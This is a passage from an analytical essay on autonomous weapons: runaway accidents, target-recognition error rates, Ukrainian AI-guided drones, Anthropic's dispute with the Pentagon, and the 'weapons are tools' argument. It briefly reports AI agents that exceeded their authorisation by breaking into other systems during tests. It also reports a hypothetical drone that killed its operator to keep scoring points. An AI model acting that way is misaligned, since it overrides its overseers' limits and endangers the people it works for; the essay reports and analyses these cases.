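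Scharre argues that better testing will make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that the failures will spread if the parts affect each other too quickly for people to react. The best counterexample, which Scharre also reports, is the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced the programme, and by 2003 it had not lost a single submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that every country could hold every autonomous weapon to the same standard, and he is probably right. But even if accidents are inevitable over a long enough time, we can infer very little about how often they will happen, because the theory is consistent with a mass killing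 every decade or one every ten thousand years.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. People often cite the incident as a case of a robot killing its own side.

In one of the first reports, *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote that the gun had swung through 360 degrees, fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. They blamed a "computer gremlin".

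The official account was quite different. Defence minister Lekota told parliament that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). The crews had set them to manual mode, in which soldiers aim the barrels and clamp them in place. One gun jammed and technicians repaired it. When it resumed firing, it swung to the left, along the line of crews, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second.

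Reports differ on how long the burst lasted. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) gives an eighth of a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives two seconds for eight shells. The first press reports gave a firing rate of 550 shells a minute, at which 15 to 20 shells would take about two seconds. On any of these figures, nobody had time to intervene.

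A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the system that turns the gun, and Engelbrecht reports that the police also cleared the software. Richard Young, a defence technology expert whom he interviewed, suspected negligence and said the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning too far, seemed not to have been in place. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, an opposition politician later demanded the full report because many questions about negligence remained unanswered.

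So the gun was not choosing targets, and according to the official account, a computer was not even aiming it. Lin and colleagues still called it a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" in December 2008, almost a year after the inquiry reported. The Lohatla accident is poor evidence about artificial intelligence, but it supports Scharre's argument about time, because a safety officer was present and could do nothing.

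It is also an example of a shared fault. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the inquiry found broken pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on such a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Yet only one of the ten guns is known to have killed anyone. A shared defect will cause a mass accident only if something triggers it in all the copies at about the same time.

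### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is closer to an autonomous weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

In the first case, the system wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate electronic system should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but it failed. The US military already knew about this weakness from exercises. The battery needed human approval to fire, and the operator, trusting the machine, gave that approval. An army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

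After that accident, the army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. Just over a week later, one battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. It was in automatic-fire mode, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten, so it launched a missile immediately. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, and investigators never established why.

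Scharre emphasises that people then regained control, which kept two accidents from becoming dozens. He argues that a Patriot with nobody to halt it could have repeated the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles. A near miss supports his argument. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on it and destroyed its radar. With 60 Patriot batteries in the war and 41,000 coalition sorties, there were many opportunities for the error to recur.

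But the case also shows that a human in the loop can add little safety. People were better at limiting the damage after an accident than at preventing one. One operator approved the wrong target, and another set off a launch without meaning to, despite the precautions the army had taken after the first accident.

### SWORDS, and a simulation that never took place

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. A soldier controlled it remotely, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The army withdrew its three robots from use before they had fired a shot. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the army official responsible for ground forces programmes, told a conference that the gun had once "started moving when it was not intended to move". According to Strange Horizons, an online magazine, headlines about a robot rebellion against its human masters soon followed.

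The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend. It said the robot had never made an uncommanded movement in Iraq, and admitted only to three minor movement problems during earlier tests. It traced these to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down to avoid overheating. Strange Horizons also reports that earlier versions had sometimes obeyed commands up to eight seconds late, and that engineers had added a kill switch. Fahey's claim that the gun moved unexpectedly contradicts the company's account, unless he meant the tests. Neither said anyone was hurt.

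There is even less evidence for the story of the drone that "killed its operator". In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of his talk described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. When its operator forbade some of the attacks, the drone killed him, and after its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. News outlets around the world reported this as an actual experiment, and some readers thought a real person had died.

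Hamilton then said he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. He still considered the outcome plausible. His scenario is a reasonable illustration of a badly specified order, but it is not evidence that a weapon has turned on its operator.

### The ceiling on a runaway

The number of people a runaway can kill has an upper limit:

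deaths ≤ weapons affected × munitions each × deaths per munition

Fuel and range lower the limit further, since a weapon can attack only the people it can reach before its fuel runs out. The figures in the table are illustrative, except for the death rate in the first row, which is the rate at Lohatla, roughly one death for every two shells.

| Hypothetical runaway | Weapons | Munitions each | Deaths per munition | Ceiling |
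|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gun that empties a 137-round magazine | 1 | 137 | 0.5 | About 70 |
| One drone with four missiles | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Two hundred single-use drones | 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Ten thousand single-use drones | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Ten thousand single-use drones, one in ten kills | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Ten large bombers | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4,000 |

Even these ceilings can be too high. The eight gun crews at Lohatla had four members each, or 32 people in all, so the faulty gun would have run out of people to hit before it reached 70.

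Deaths per munition vary most, because a small drone will rarely kill more than a few people, but a missile that hits an airliner can kill hundreds. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation concluded that the ship's automated combat system had worked and that the crew had misread its data. An autonomous air-defence system that misidentified airliners as bombers could kill a thousand people with a handful of missiles, unless air traffic controllers cleared the airspace first.

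How quickly the ten thousand drones take off may matter more than how many there are. If they launch at a hundred a minute and someone notices the fault and halts the launch after ten minutes, only a thousand will be in the air. At one death for every ten drones, about a hundred people will die instead of a thousand. If all ten thousand are already flying and cannot receive a recall order, noticing the fault won't help. Launching in stages is therefore a safeguard, though it gives up some of the surprise that makes a massed attack useful.

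Whether a runaway reaches the scale of a weapon of mass destruction depends on how many deaths the threshold requires. One gun at Lohatla killed nearly as many people as the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, so the lowest threshold is too low to be useful. The ten thousand drones would reach a threshold of one thousand deaths if at least one in ten killed somebody. If every drone killed one person, the toll would still be a seventh of the number the Hiroshima bomb killed at once.

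Those drones would also have to be armed, active and near large numbers of people when the fault occurred. Weapons that attack only radars or tanks would not kill many civilians by mistake unless the fault also changed what they recognised as a target. Scharre thought in 2016 that the military value of autonomous weapons aimed at people was "questionable, at best", but Choussat argues that states may want them as a deterrent.

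A runaway will usually kill fewer people than a deliberate attack with the same weapons, because an attacker can send them to a crowded city, while a fault occurs wherever they happen to be. So the runaway claim, like the scalability claim, requires somebody to first build and deploy the weapons in very large numbers. But it doesn't require anyone to want a massacre, and a government that kept a hundred thousand such drones purely for defence would still risk one.

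Fuel also limits how long the killing could go on. Unless people refuelled them, small drones would come down within minutes or hours, and Scharre's larger ones within a day. Weapons that wait on the ground could stay dangerous much longer. Scharre mentions the possibility of "accidental mining", in which weapons that no longer respond to commands make a wide area unsafe even if they never fire.

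### When opposing machines react to each other

The ceiling covers only the people whom the faulty weapons kill themselves. It does not cover a war that they start.

Scharre's main example of machines setting each other off is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that one program had sold a large number of futures contracts tied to share prices unusually quickly, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to it and to each other. Others dispute this, and prosecutors later accused a trader in London of manipulating the market, but most analysts agree that automated trading made the fall worse. Stock exchanges have since strengthened their "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. More than a thousand of these halts occurred on one day in August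 2015.

In war, no outside authority can halt both sides. Neither side will show the other its software, so nobody can test in advance how the two systems will interact. An autonomous drone patrolling a disputed border might fire on an enemy vehicle that would be a lawful target in wartime, even though the drone's government wanted no attack. The other side's automated defences might shoot back at once. Both sides could suffer casualties before anyone understood what had happened.

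Unlike trading programs, which can buy and sell shares thousands of times a second at almost no cost, weapons use up ammunition and destroy each other. An exchange of fire between two groups of drones would therefore probably end quickly. It would become a large war only if people, or other automated systems with far more weapons, responded to it.

People don't always respond to a warning of attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve many more, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

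A different report from Petrov might not have led to war, because his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. But the incident shows that a false alarm can put two nuclear powers at risk even when no weapon has malfunctioned. A clash between autonomous weapons could create a similar danger, and real casualties would make the alarm more convincing. This is the most plausible way for a small fault to lead to deaths on the scale of Hiroshima, but nuclear weapons would cause most of them, and under present arrangements a human would have to order their use.

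## Do autonomous weapons do exactly what they are told?

An autonomous weapon almost always runs its software correctly, but it may still attack someone its commander never meant it to attack. Before it strikes, people have to turn the commander's order into a description of the target, and a recognition program has to compare that description with camera images. Either step can go wrong even when no part of the weapon breaks, unlike at Lohatla, where a part of the gun did break.

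### The case for obedient machines

People who defend autonomous weapons often say that machines, unlike soldiers, simply carry out their instructions. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love “killer robots”*, an article for the engineering magazine Design World, atesmeh (2013) wrote that even robots that act without human input "cannot help but follow their programming". The article adds that robots can combine cameras, infrared and radar to check whether a person is holding a gun or an ice cream.

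*In Defence of Combat Robots*, a 2018 Quillette essay, treats distinction largely as a problem of recognising objects. It notes that a Microsoft phone app for blind people could already describe a person's age, gender and clothes. It argues that once software has recognised a target, a look-up table can match it to a weapon, such as an anti-tank missile for a tank or a bullet for an infantryman. The essay concedes that a tank next to a kindergarten is a harder case, but not an impossible one.

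The essay also argues that the machine makes no decisions. If a programmer writes a rule to shoot anyone who wears an enemy uniform and carries a weapon, the programmer makes the decision when installing the rule, and the machine only executes it. The essay makes much the same argument about software that learns from examples, because people choose the examples.

The essay concedes that a machine could misclassify a target or miss a morally relevant detail, but argues that people do this too. In 2014, human operators shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The essay claims that an advanced autonomous weapon could have identified the airliner as civilian in 50 milliseconds by sending it an electronic query. The comparison with human error is fair, since nobody expects soldiers to be infallible. But an electronic identification check did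 not stop a Patriot battery from shooting down a British Tornado in 2003.

### Code, wording and intent

An autonomous weapon can follow orders in three senses. It executes its code if its computer carries out the program's instructions. It matches the order's wording if the person it attacks fits the commander's description. It matches the commander's intent if the commander, knowing all the facts, would have wanted that person attacked.

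The claim in Design World is true of the code, but it is also true of every working computer. The F-22 computers that shut down at the International Date Line were following their programming. A weapon that an enemy had hacked would also execute its code perfectly, but the code would now be the enemy's. Quillette's essay accepts that such a weapon might "defect" in mid-battle and kill friendly troops.

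The argument about installation has a similar weakness, because a programmer can choose the rule without knowing who will meet its conditions. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the weapon's choice depends on its camera images, which the operator does not have at launch. He accepts the essay's claim that the machine has no will of its own, but disagrees about how much control a person has after choosing a rule but before knowing whom the weapon will kill.

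### From an order to a strike

Suppose a commander expects enemy fighters to cross a valley between six and eight in the morning, and orders an autonomous drone to attack armed men there during those hours. Her staff have to translate "armed men in the valley" into things a sensor can detect, such as a human shape, a long object in its hands and a position inside a boundary on the map. The drone's recognition program scores each person against this description, and the drone attacks anyone whose score is high enough.

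Suppose a drone ordered to attack armed people detects a farmer carrying a hoe in the morning haze. Its software classifies the hoe as a rifle, and the drone kills him. The drone has executed its code, but it has not followed the order as worded, because the farmer was unarmed. In his Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn notes that even software that can reliably tell a rake from a rifle would have to do so when the object is hidden or disguised.

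Now suppose the farmer carries a shotgun to protect his sheep. The software correctly recognises a gun, so the attack matches the wording of the order exactly. But by "armed men" the commander meant enemy fighters, which a soldier from the area would probably have understood. A better camera wouldn't help, because the software had already identified the gun correctly.

A wounded enemy soldier is even harder for the software to judge. The law of war forbids attacking someone whose wounds have put him out of the fight, provided he does nothing hostile. Kallenborn notes that an injured soldier may become a valid target again if he aims his weapon at the attacker. So the software would have to tell from an image whether a man lying beside his rifle is unconscious, resting or waiting in ambush.

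Someone may also surrender after the drone has selected him. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its crew guided him across the lines. He survived because people were watching the video and could change their minds. A drone that checks only for armed men cannot recognise a surrender, so a soldier who gives up with a rifle still on his back would remain a target.

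| Person the drone attacks | Does it execute its code? | Does the person fit the wording? | Does the attack fit the intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter with a rifle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farmer with a hoe | Yes | No | No |
| Farmer with a shotgun | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unconscious soldier still holding a rifle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soldier surrendering with a rifle on his back | Yes | Yes | No |

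In every row of the table, the weapon follows its programming, so knowing that it does so does not help anyone predict whom it will kill.

The commander could add exceptions for people who are wounded or surrendering, but the drone would need to recognise each exception, and it would sometimes get that wrong too. A look-up table can't solve the problem because it starts from the label the recognition program gives it. If that label is just "infantryman", the table will assign the man a bullet even if he is wounded.

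One way to narrow the gap between the wording of an order and what the commander intends is to work out the order more thoroughly beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modeled on the documents in which patients say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would set out what an autonomous system may do, without time pressure and with expert advice. They would also train with the system and watch simulations, slowed down if it acts too fast for people to follow.

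A simulation of the valley might well reveal the problem with the shotgun, but only if someone thought to include an armed farmer. Devitt leaves open whether anyone can predict the behaviour of autonomous systems well enough to meet the ethical and legal concerns.

The problem is smaller when the target is a machine. Design World's example of a real autonomous robot is the Phalanx naval gun. Radar can directly check for "anything flying very fast towards this ship", and few harmless objects fit that description. Kallenborn accepts that targets at sea are easier to identify too, because warships look different from civilian vessels and no trees hide them. The case that autonomous weapons do what they are told is much stronger for these weapons than for a drone that hunts people on land.

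### Why recognition has an error rate

The rule in Quillette's essay is less precise than it sounds, because nobody can write a complete rule for what a rifle looks like from every angle and in every light. Engineers instead give a program many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The program then calculates a score for each new image, and the engineers choose how high the score must be before the program reports an armed person.

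The program follows its instructions throughout. But nobody can list in advance all the images that will score highly enough, so engineers have to test it on a sample and count its mistakes. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, military analyst Oleksii Hetman says drone AI compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

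Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes if most of the people in view are civilians. Suppose a program is 99% accurate, meaning it correctly flags 99% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. If it scans a town of 10,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters, it will flag about 50 fighters and 100 civilians. About two-thirds of the people it flags will therefore be civilians.

The result depends on how many fighters there are:

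| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 50 | About 50 | About 100 | 67% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 100 | 91% |

If the program misidentifies the same proportion of civilians and fighters, it will flag more civilians than fighters whenever fighters' share of the people in view is below the error rate. That threshold is 1% for a program that is 99% accurate and 5% for one that is 95% accurate. The same program could therefore flag mostly fighters at the front and mostly civilians in a town behind it.

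Engineers can require a higher score before the program flags anybody. If this cut the share of civilians flagged to 0.1% but the program caught only 80% of fighters, it would flag 40 fighters and about 10 civilians in the town of 10,000. That is much better, but someone still has to decide how many fighters the program may miss to avoid killing one civilian. The engineers may make that choice long before the commander gives an order, and she may never learn what they chose.

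Repeated scanning increases the risk to civilians if one high score is enough to flag someone as a target. A civilian with a 1% chance of being flagged on each scan would have almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once in ten independent scans. Requiring several scans to agree would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't protect a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle in every scan.

The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, who also make mistakes and may be surrounded by civilians. But a soldier can often shout a warning, wait or ask someone who knows the area. There seem to be no published error rates from the field that would allow a fair comparison of how well drones and soldiers tell fighters from civilians. Without them, there is little support for the confidence in machines expressed in Quillette or for its critics' confidence in people.

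Software may also be less accurate in a new place than it was in a test. In September 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* that up to 12 companies will be able to train software on a Ukrainian database with over 6 million detections. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones in the database, but does not mention civilians. Real battlefield images are surely better than invented ones, but if nearly everyone carrying a long object in the training images is a soldier, the software may learn to treat anyone carrying a long object as a soldier.

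### What drones in Ukraine can recognise

The evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns terminal guidance, which steers a drone in the last part of its flight. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If that is right, software can greatly improve a drone's chance of reaching the target its pilot chose.

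Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed programme for military technology, have since tested this ability under the same rules for each company. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026) reports that seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed.

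To pass, a company needed at least two hits in three attempts. A drone that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing, so the result does not show near-perfect reliability. It also shows little about whether the drones can tell military targets from civilian ones, because the reported task was to hit a vehicle, with no mention of a civilian vehicle to avoid. The ministry said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but that humans still decided when to use the guidance.

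Reports from the front describe a similar division of labour. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target. *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* (2026), an article about the interview on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, says that a human first marks the target for the software.

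This software makes the drone more likely to hit the target a person chose, but it can't correct a bad choice. It also lets the drone continue an attack after jamming has cut the link, when the pilot can no longer call it off if the target surrenders.

Longer independent flights leave more room for error. An expert in UNN's report describes a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, has a system error on the way and endangers friendly troops or civilians. He expects that in the medium term operators will still guide drones to the right area, even if the drones then search for targets alone.

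### AI agents and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Some had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were acting as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers and choosing their own steps.

Such incidents are only partly relevant to weapons. An agent that can write programs and use the internet may pursue its task in a way nobody foresaw. In a small drone, the recognition program can only label what the camera sees, and the rest of the software can only steer towards it, so the drone may attack the wrong person but cannot plan a break-in. The incidents would matter more if armies used general-purpose models to direct their weapons. They also show that software can work without a fault and still do something its developers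 never wanted.

The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In a further statement, quoted by TechCentral.ie, he said that using current models in such weapons would endanger American troops and civilians.

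Amodei wrote that the weapons might prove critical for national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. His statement gives no error rate or test result, so it is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it comes from a manufacturer that knows its product well. It is also weak evidence about the much simpler software in Ukrainian drones. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

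The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banning defence contractors from doing business with it. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge, ruled against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind these actions as "slim". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes Lin's finding that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Her finding compares Claude with its rivals and doesn't imply that any of them is reliable enough for a weapon.

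The government worried that Claude might refuse to help. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the Justice Department argued that the company's restrictions risked disabling military systems during operations. The Pentagon also objected to a private company constraining military action at all. Reliability tests could not settle that objection because it is about authority.

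In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. The court found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. The court split two to one, and by mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling. The judges had to decide only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, so their ruling is weak evidence about how often Claude would refuse an order.

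Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore worried about different failures, but neither counted on the model to do exactly what its user wanted.

### Would greater precision answer the critics?

Kallenborn and Russell both warn that drone swarms could be weapons of mass destruction, and they discussed this together on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). But their worries about precision are almost opposite.

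Kallenborn thinks swarms count as weapons of mass destruction partly because they are "inherently" unable to tell military targets from civilian ones. He argues that as a swarm grows, people can no longer control each drone, so the drones have to select targets themselves. Selecting targets reliably may take near-human artificial intelligence, which he thinks is unlikely to come soon, if ever.

"Inherently" is too strong for this argument. Kallenborn himself says that the difficulty varies from place to place, and better software might eventually solve the problem he describes, unlike the indiscriminate effects of a nuclear bomb. He has good reason to think that current swarms would be indiscriminate in a crowded town, but they could become more discriminating and still be able to kill as many people.

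Russell's film *Slaughterbots* depends on drones that accurately recognise the faces of the people they have been sent to kill. The Future of Life Institute warns in *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* that weapons could also target whole groups, selecting victims by perceived age, gender, race, ethnicity or religious dress, and so raise the risk of ethnic cleansing and genocide.

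Quillette's essay praises the phone app for recognising nearly the same traits: age, gender, skin pigment and clothes. The essay takes the app's abilities as evidence that machines can learn to comply with the law of war. But apart from a uniform, none of these traits shows that a person is a lawful target. Software could recognise them well and still be unable to tell whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter.

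The same weapon can therefore justify both fears. A commander who wants to obey the law needs a weapon that makes very few mistakes, but someone who wants to massacre an ethnic group can tolerate many, because the drones will still kill most of the intended victims and he may not care who else they kill. A program that wrongly flags one person in five would be useless for lawful attacks in a town but might be accurate enough for a massacre.

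The roboticist Ron Arkin thinks the precision of autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use robots only for attacks they would otherwise have made with soldiers, which he compares to assuming that they would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. If robots killed half as many civilians per attack but armies made ten times as many attacks, five times as many civilians would die.

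Better recognition would weaken Kallenborn's objection, and perhaps one day remove it, but it would strengthen Russell's.

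## Is a weapon only as lethal as the person who uses it?

A weapon's user decides whether to attack, but the weapon greatly affects how many people die. In Chicago in the 1960s, knife and gun attacks grew out of much the same kinds of quarrels, but the gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill. Autonomous weapons could make a far larger difference, because one person could launch thousands of them.

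Even so, a weapon will kill only by accident if nobody wants to kill. This is a weaker claim than defenders of the operator argument usually want to establish.

### The case that robots are only tools

David Szelowski, in *Mad, Mad Killer Robots*, compares an autonomous robot to a hammer. Someone can use it to drive a nail or murder a neighbour, but the hammer can't tell the difference, so the ethical choice belongs to the person holding it. Szelowski, a retired lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps Reserve, thinks critics confuse "autonomous" with "independent". A robot may choose its own route to an objective, but it works within a chain of command and, unlike a soldier, cannot go rogue. If a commander sends it to secure an area, people have already set its criteria for firing, as they do when they switch an anti-missile battery to automatic.

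In *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* (The New York Times, 2018), a military ethicist and Iraq war veteran imagines a group of people who carry out, step by step, the same procedure as a killer robot's software. The author asks whether this army would be any less troubling than the robot, and what exactly we would ban if we wanted to ban it. The author concludes that killer robots are proxies for the people who design, buy and deploy them, and worries that talk of machines acting without human control lets those people escape blame.

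Put together, the operator argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon has no aims of its own, even if it is autonomous.
2. People decide when to use it and what it may attack, though they may do so by setting rules in advance.
3. A missile does the same damage whether a person or a robot fires it.
4. So a weapon is only as lethal as the person who uses it, and autonomous weapons pose no special danger in themselves.

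The conclusion doesn't follow, though few critics would deny that today's weapons have no aims or that a missile's explosion is the same whoever fires it. Comparing one missile with another doesn't show how many missiles one person can fire. The comparison with an imagined army also leaves out numbers. The army could follow the same procedure as ten thousand drones, but it might need ten thousand people to do the same work, and somebody would have to recruit all of them and get them to agree to it.

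Szelowski accepts that robots will make mistakes. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, after a pilot mistook them for Iraqi ones and a controller authorised him to fire. Szelowski thinks a robot might have done the same, or might have noticed that the helicopters were the wrong shape. He would call a robot's mistake human, because humans would have written its criteria. That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but if every error is human by definition, no accident can count against his view, and we can't use it to predict how many people such accidents will kill.

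### Does it matter whether tools contain values?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a more general version of the tool argument in his essay "Guns don't kill, people kill". Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's reasoning in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* in order to rebut it. In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if objects contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining the objects. Since we can't, Pitt concludes that objects either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

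Pitt's main example is a group of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to block buses and so keep Black New Yorkers who relied on buses away from the beaches. Historians dispute this claim, but Pitt objects on different grounds. He asks where on the blueprint he should look for the racism. He can find the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing that marks one of those numbers as expressing a value and the other as ordinary engineering.

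Miller replies that a value may be present even if most people overlook it. For example, high bars across a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, though other people may not notice what the bars are for. He suggests that an object embodies a value if its physical features are necessary for some value-laden function and have no other reasonable justification. By that standard, the explosive charge in the *Slaughterbots* drone would presumably embody a value, since its only use is to kill.

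Miller seems to have the stronger argument, but the operator argument doesn't depend on which of them is right. Even if Pitt is right that weapons are morally neutral, the choice of weapon could still greatly affect the number of deaths. A boulder contains no values, yet a large one rolling into a village will kill more people than a small one.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour objects that the tool argument is also wrong about the user. He first made his argument about guns in *On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994) and later included it in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope*. He starts from the slogan that guns kill people and the National Rifle Association's reply that people do. As he tells it, supporters of gun control think that a gun can turn an angry citizen into a criminal, while the association treats the gun as a neutral carrier of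 its owner's will.

Latour thinks both sides wrongly assume that the gun and the person each have a fixed nature before the person picks up the gun. In his view, a person holding a gun is a new kind of actor, who may have a new goal. Someone who wanted only to injure an enemy may want to kill him after picking up a gun. Latour therefore divides responsibility for the killing between the person and the gun.

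People's own accounts support this only in part. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and says it felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts his experience with that of Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. Canada wrote that the gun made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. A gun can evidently change what some people, though not all, want to do.

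A weapon may change how many people its user kills even if it leaves the user's aims unchanged. This claim is easier to test than how often weapons change their users' aims, which we don't have to settle.

### The same weapon in different hands

One test is to keep the weapon the same and change the user. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), written with fellow philosopher Jai Galliott, John Forge gives several historical cases. Soviet factories built T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, and Forge thinks they were right to. The Soviet army later used tanks of the same design to suppress an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956.

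The Mauser carbine is a grimmer example. It was the German army's standard infantry weapon early in the Second World War. The Einsatzgruppen, the killing squads that followed the army into the Soviet Union, also used it in shootings that killed at least a million innocent people. The rifle worked the same way on the battlefield and at the execution pits, but different people held it, under different orders, and their victims at the pits could not shoot back.

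The operator argument is at its strongest here. Nobody could have predicted these massacres by examining a Mauser.

Forge draws a different lesson from the same cases. A design outlasts the people it was meant for, so no designer can be confident that only justified users will have it. He came to this view through the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who conceived it were dismayed when it was used in a different context. He also argues that weapons are the only objects designed primarily to kill. A terrorist can drive a truck into a crowd, but its designer meant it to carry goods. Forge concludes that all weapons research is wrong.

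Galliott finds this far too demanding. He thinks designers share responsibility with governments and commanders, and should stay involved to build safeguards. For example, a missile that could recognise the Red Cross symbol might abort a strike on a hospital. He may well be right that refusing to design weapons would leave the work to less scrupulous people. But a safeguard will protect civilians only if later users leave it in place, so it doesn't fully answer Forge's point about designs that change hands.

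### Different weapons in similar hands

The other test is to keep the user the same and change the weapon. Nobody can ethically run that experiment, but police records come fairly close.

In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), Franklin Zimring examined an objection that closely resembles the operator argument: someone who wants to kill will find a weapon, so removing guns would save few lives. He accepted this for gangland killings but found that they were not typical. Chicago police attributed 82% of the city's homicides in 1967 to quarrels over matters such as money, drink or domestic disputes. In 54% of cases, they noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Many attackers had probably never firmly decided to kill.

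Zimring then counted the knife and gun attacks that Chicago police recorded from 1965 to 1967. The last column of the table follows from his counts.

| Weapon | Non-fatal attacks | Homicides | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
| Gun | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

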